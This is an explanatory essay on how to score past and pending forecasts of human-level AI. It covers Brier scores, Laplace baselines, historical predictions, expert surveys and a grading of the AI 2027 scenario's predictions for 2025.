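Since the 1950s, researchers have predicted the year human-level AI would arrive, but few people have gone back to score those predictions. The year alone is rarely enough to score a forecast, because forecasters often don't say clearly what they expect to happen, and many of the predicted years are still in the future.

### A grading procedure

A fair grade takes five steps:

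1. Find the forecast in its original wording and context.
2. Decide which event it is about and what evidence would settle it, ideally before looking at the outcome.
3. Grade the inputs, such as chip prices and budgets, separately from the AI's abilities and its arrival date.
4. Compare the forecast with a simple baseline that anyone could have used at the time.
5. If the forecaster gave probabilities, score them.

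Original wording matters because well-known quotations are often misleading. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016) traced the quotation to its source and found that Simon also expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face services. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and other researchers accused the reporter of inventing material.

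The predicted event can be hard to observe. The definition of an Automated Coder, for example, depends on a choice between human engineers and AI that no company is likely to face in public. Graders therefore have to agree in advance on what other evidence will count. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to restate Anthropic's loosely worded forecast of "powerful AI" precisely enough that it can be proved true or false.

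A grader can use Laplace's rule of succession as the baseline. If something hasn't happened in n years of trying, the rule puts the chance that it happens within the next m years at m / (n + m + 1). Counting from the Dartmouth conference of 1956, AI research was 64 years old in 2020, so the rule gave a 13% chance of success by 2030 and 32% by 2050. Cotra's model gave 8% and 46% for the chance that the necessary compute would be affordable by those years. If transformative AI arrives by 2030, this crude rule will have done better than her model. But the result depends heavily on the starting year. Counting from 2012, when the current wave of neural networks began, the rule gives 53% by 2030, so the grader has to choose the starting year before knowing the outcome.

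### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so an average above 0.25 is worse than admitting ignorance.

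If the true chance is p and the forecaster states q, the average score over many similar events is

expected score = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term is luck, which no forecaster can remove. The second is the forecaster's error, which disappears only when q equals p. Forecasters therefore get the best expected score by stating what they believe.

Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening, and one forecaster gives it 40% while another gives it 10%. The 40% forecast is closer and has the better expected Brier score (0.22 against 0.25, where lower is better). But 70% of the time the event doesn't happen, and the 10% forecast scores better. Even over 100 independent events of this kind, the better forecaster has the better total score only about 84% of the time. Someone who forecasts the arrival of human-level AI is forecasting a single event, so the outcome is very weak evidence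 about the method.

### Grading a date that is still ahead

A forecaster who gives a full distribution assigns a probability to every year, including those that have passed. The curve Legg published in 2011 implies a chance of human-level AGI of about 9% by the end of 2020, 28% by the end of 2023 and 43% by the end of 2025. If AGI had not arrived by those dates, his scores are 0.01, 0.08 and 0.19. These scores are respectable, and his median year has not yet ended.

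Scores taken before the event favour whoever expected it latest, though. Someone who gave 1% for each of those years would have a nearly perfect record so far. If AGI arrived in 2027, that person would score 0.98 on the question for that year and Legg about 0.18, more than enough to reverse their order. We can use interim scores to identify forecasters who were wrongly confident of an early date, but not to confirm that a later date was right.

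Members of the AI Futures Project published distributions that graders can score later. In August, their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave these dates for an Automated Coder. The last two columns show the Brier scores for the claim that it arrives by January 2030.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Score if it arrives | Score if it doesn't |
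|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | about 0.01 | about 0.8 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

All three forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown. If one happens, a grader may have to void the question, leaving the forecasts unscored for a reason unrelated to the forecasters' skill.

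A grader can mark unresolved forecasts as undecided. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, lists his forecast of AGI by 2027 as undecided, with 18 months left. It notes that AI had not yet shown that it could do research on its own from start to finish.

Revisions are another partial test of a forecast. A forecaster's probability for a fixed claim, such as AGI by 2030, should not change in a direction that people can predict. If new evidence keeps moving it the same way, the forecaster probably gave too little weight to evidence that was already available.

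### Was AI repeatedly over-promised?

The best-known study of AI dates, by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala in 2012, used 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' dates looked much like everyone else's, but Grace later found that this comparison rested on a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded how people had arrived at their dates rather than who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, so their study is not evidence that expertise is useless for predicting when AI will arrive.

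Muehlhauser read histories of the field and looked up the original sources to find out whether AI had been repeatedly over-promised. He concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers often exaggerate even the hype of that period. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because they remembered the earlier failures. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial expert systems.

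On Muehlhauser's reading, there was one period of excessive optimism about human-level AI, and many researchers didn't share it even then. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years and 42% expected it later still. The first group was wrong, but nearly three-quarters of the respondents had expected it to take longer. Muehlhauser calls his findings impressions from a short study and wondered whether someone else reading similar sources would reach the same ones.

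The sample of surviving predictions is also narrow. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of one widely used collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Members of such groups talk to each other, so a hundred forecasts may contain only a few independent opinions. Bold claims are more likely to survive than a researcher's remark that he had no idea.

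Forecasters can also revise a predicted date before it arrives. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would begin an explosive growth in science by about 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. In eight years his date had become 16 years later, before the first date arrived. A study that included only his latest forecast could not have marked him wrong until 2004. Graders should therefore score every version, each relative to its publication date.

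### Forecasts of other technologies

Because so few forecasts of AI dates have resolved, researchers have also studied how well futurists predicted technology in general. The most famous test concerns *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener that listed 100 innovations as very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale, and counted it as accurate if its average rating was at least "good". About 45% of the forecasts met that standard.

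Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, accepts Albright's grades and asks how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates, which he takes to mean they expected about that share to come true. If they gave each forecast a 90% chance, a 45% success rate produces an average Brier score of 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. They may have meant something weaker, since elsewhere they denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

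Three of the four best-rated forecasts were about computers or communications, including "pervasive business use of computers". Two of the four worst-rated were about human hibernation. This fits the idea that steady trends in electronics make some forecasts easier, but eight extreme cases can't establish it. We also don't know how obvious the successful forecasts seemed in 1967, because nobody asked other experts about the same list.

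In Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*,

 the forecasters are three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky chose them because they were famous for their stories and not for correct predictions. At his request, the consultancy Arb Research spent about eight weeks searching 475 files, roughly a third of their non-fiction, and graded the predictions that looked 30 or more years ahead.

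| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Share correct, ambiguous left out | Share correct, ambiguous counted as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky judges the combined record of the three as mediocre but far from hopeless. This conclusion supported his argument at the time that people should take forecasts of transformative AI seriously, though he published the data for others to check. Only 18 resolved predictions were difficult, purely technological and clearly dated, and 11 of those were correct. Arb had to supply dates for most of the others, usually using the average for that writer's dated predictions.

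The grade given to a vaguely worded prediction can depend on how strict the grader is, and readers who checked the data found some grades too harsh and others too generous. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than in fifty years. Arb marked this wrong because it took him to mean mass travel, but one reader pointed out that Sputnik flew eight years after he wrote. Arb had also given him credit for predicting that a giant electronic brain would control all aircraft, because of autopilots and a military command aircraft. After a complaint, it agreed to change that grade to ambiguous.

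Scores also depend on how partial successes are counted. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts. The success rate is 48% if partial hits count as misses and 57% if they get half credit.

Kurzweil's record is more relevant to AI timelines because he reasons from exponential growth in computing. His 1999 predictions were much less accurate for 2019 than for 2009. Karnofsky reports that about as many of the predictions for 2009 were true as false. Of those for 2019, 52% were plainly false, and false or weakly false ones outnumbered true ones by almost three to one.

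### Surveys and forecasting panels

In 2016 Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 specific milestones. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded their median answers in 2023 and found six too early and six too late, with only one outside the experts' 90% range. It also graded a repeat of the survey from summer 2022. AI had reached nine milestones earlier than those experts predicted and none later, and eight of the nine fell outside their 90% range.

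Some of the nine milestones had been met before the survey. The researchers expected AI to play poker at championship level in 2027, although a program had beaten leading professionals in 2019. The median forecasts for five more milestones were four to ten years, but ChatGPT met them three months after the survey closed.

Alexander suspects that respondents picked a number of years that sounded reasonable. In the six years between the surveys, the median milestone date moved three years later, about half the shift expected if researchers always placed milestones the same number of years away. An answer of "in about seven years" looked accurate when given in 2016 but far too late when given in 2022.

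The good grade for 2016 also depended on when he did the grading. Those experts expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2066. AI systems were proving new theorems by October 2026, and if any of those theorems meets that standard, the forecast was about 40 years too late. Nobody could have counted this error in 2023, because a forecast can be shown to be too late only after the event has happened.

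People who forecast regularly have done better, at least over short periods. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat Laplace's rule in both groups, but by about 30% less on the AI questions, perhaps because those questions were harder.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who answered a survey about the end of 2025. Most of them read an AI newsletter or its social media posts, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

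| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
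| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good except for a large miss on Cybench. The revenue forecast was low partly because the survey gave an out-of-date starting figure. With the correct starting figure, tripling in a year would have given about $19 billion, which was still far too low. Cotra, who came third, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts had been somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

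A panel with more varied views was more cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP project regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that the panel raised its expectations of AI's impact in the nine months before its survey of April and May 2026. Even so, using a demanding definition of AGI and assuming it arrives this century, the median expert still put it at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

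That is a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but it doesn't determine by how much. An expert may have expected low scores and also believed that high scores would do little to bring AGI closer. In that case, only the first belief has proved wrong.

### AI 2027 against the record

The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, is unusually easy to grade because it contains dated numbers. Its authors measure the pace of progress, which is the speed of real events relative to the scenario. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario was published. The scenario had the leading company reach $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI reached it in October, after about six months instead of two, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace.

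In February, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging the individual predictions gives a higher figure, 75%, because seven of the 15 concerned compute, which was mostly on pace. If those seven were exactly on pace, the other eight averaged 53%. The authors preferred to average by category so that compute would not dominate. Even the compute result is uncertain, since outsiders don't know whether anyone had trained a model substantially larger than GPT-4.5.

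The other predictions varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. In the scenario, SWE-bench Verified scores rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual model reached 74.5%.

The grade for 80% time horizons depends on which forecast is used. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central curve from the group's model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on its published graph, which contained an error. A grader who follows the original wording should use the published graph. The 1.04 figure is relevant to whether the underlying model was sound.

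In August the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to 70–90%. The two grades aren't directly comparable, because the project dropped old items from the second, including the disappointing benchmark predictions for mid-2025. The project also recorded clear misses, since China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, public concern about AI had not grown as predicted, and the leading companies' security was weaker than in the scenario.

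An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, had found progress only about a month behind the forecast in autumn 2025, but it covered the predictions that were easiest to verify. Naam judged the forecast much more harshly, based on real research tasks at OpenAI.

AI's contribution to research speed was well behind the scenario in both gradings. After the first, one of the authors commented on the AI Futures Project blog that they had overestimated that contribution at the start of 2025, so the grade arguably understated its growth since then. By November the contribution was ahead of the scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* from METR's investigation at Anthropic that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a level reached five months later in AI 2027.

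Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. If the 1.7 figure is right, that forecast scores at least 0.92, close to the worst possible. But METR's own range for the total acceleration was 1.3 to 3, so the result is too uncertain for a final grade. The item was never well measured, since a single investigation could move it from well behind schedule to ahead of it.

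After METR's findings, the update's authors all expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance at a little under 50% and argues that many people now updating their forecasts should have done so months earlier. The group has revised its timelines in both directions, lengthening them during 2025. The August forecasts still need their own score, separate from their authors' current views.

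### Have compute-based models done better?

Nobody can yet rank compute-based models, surveys and personal judgement by the accuracy of their AGI dates, because people don't agree that any of the main events has happened. But their forecasts of the inputs to AI progress can be compared. Cotra did much better than the superforecasters of 2022 on the cost of training runs, and the superforecasters did better on algorithmic progress, though only for image recognition.

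Revisions to the forecasts give a little more evidence. The median date in surveys of AI researchers moved from 2061 in 2016 to 2047 in 2023, and Cotra's median moved from 2050 to 2040 in two years. Judged by the later forecasts, both original dates were too late. If human-level AI arrives around 2030, Cotra's original date will have been closer than the 2016 survey's, but Kurzweil's and Legg's dates, which rested on much simpler reasoning, will have been closer than either. If it arrives in 2060, the ranking will be nearly reversed.

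The categories also overlap. Cotra used judgement to weight her anchors, Legg's intuitive forecast drew on Kurzweil's computing trends, and many survey respondents know those trends well. The compute-based models share data and advisers, so agreement among their dates is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasts.

It would be fairer to ask modellers, researchers and superforecasters the same questions on the same day, using questions that resolve within a year or two. Even then, the results might not show who is right about AGI. In the survey for 2025, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as people who expected them later. The two groups disagreed less about the next year's scores than about what those scores would lead to.
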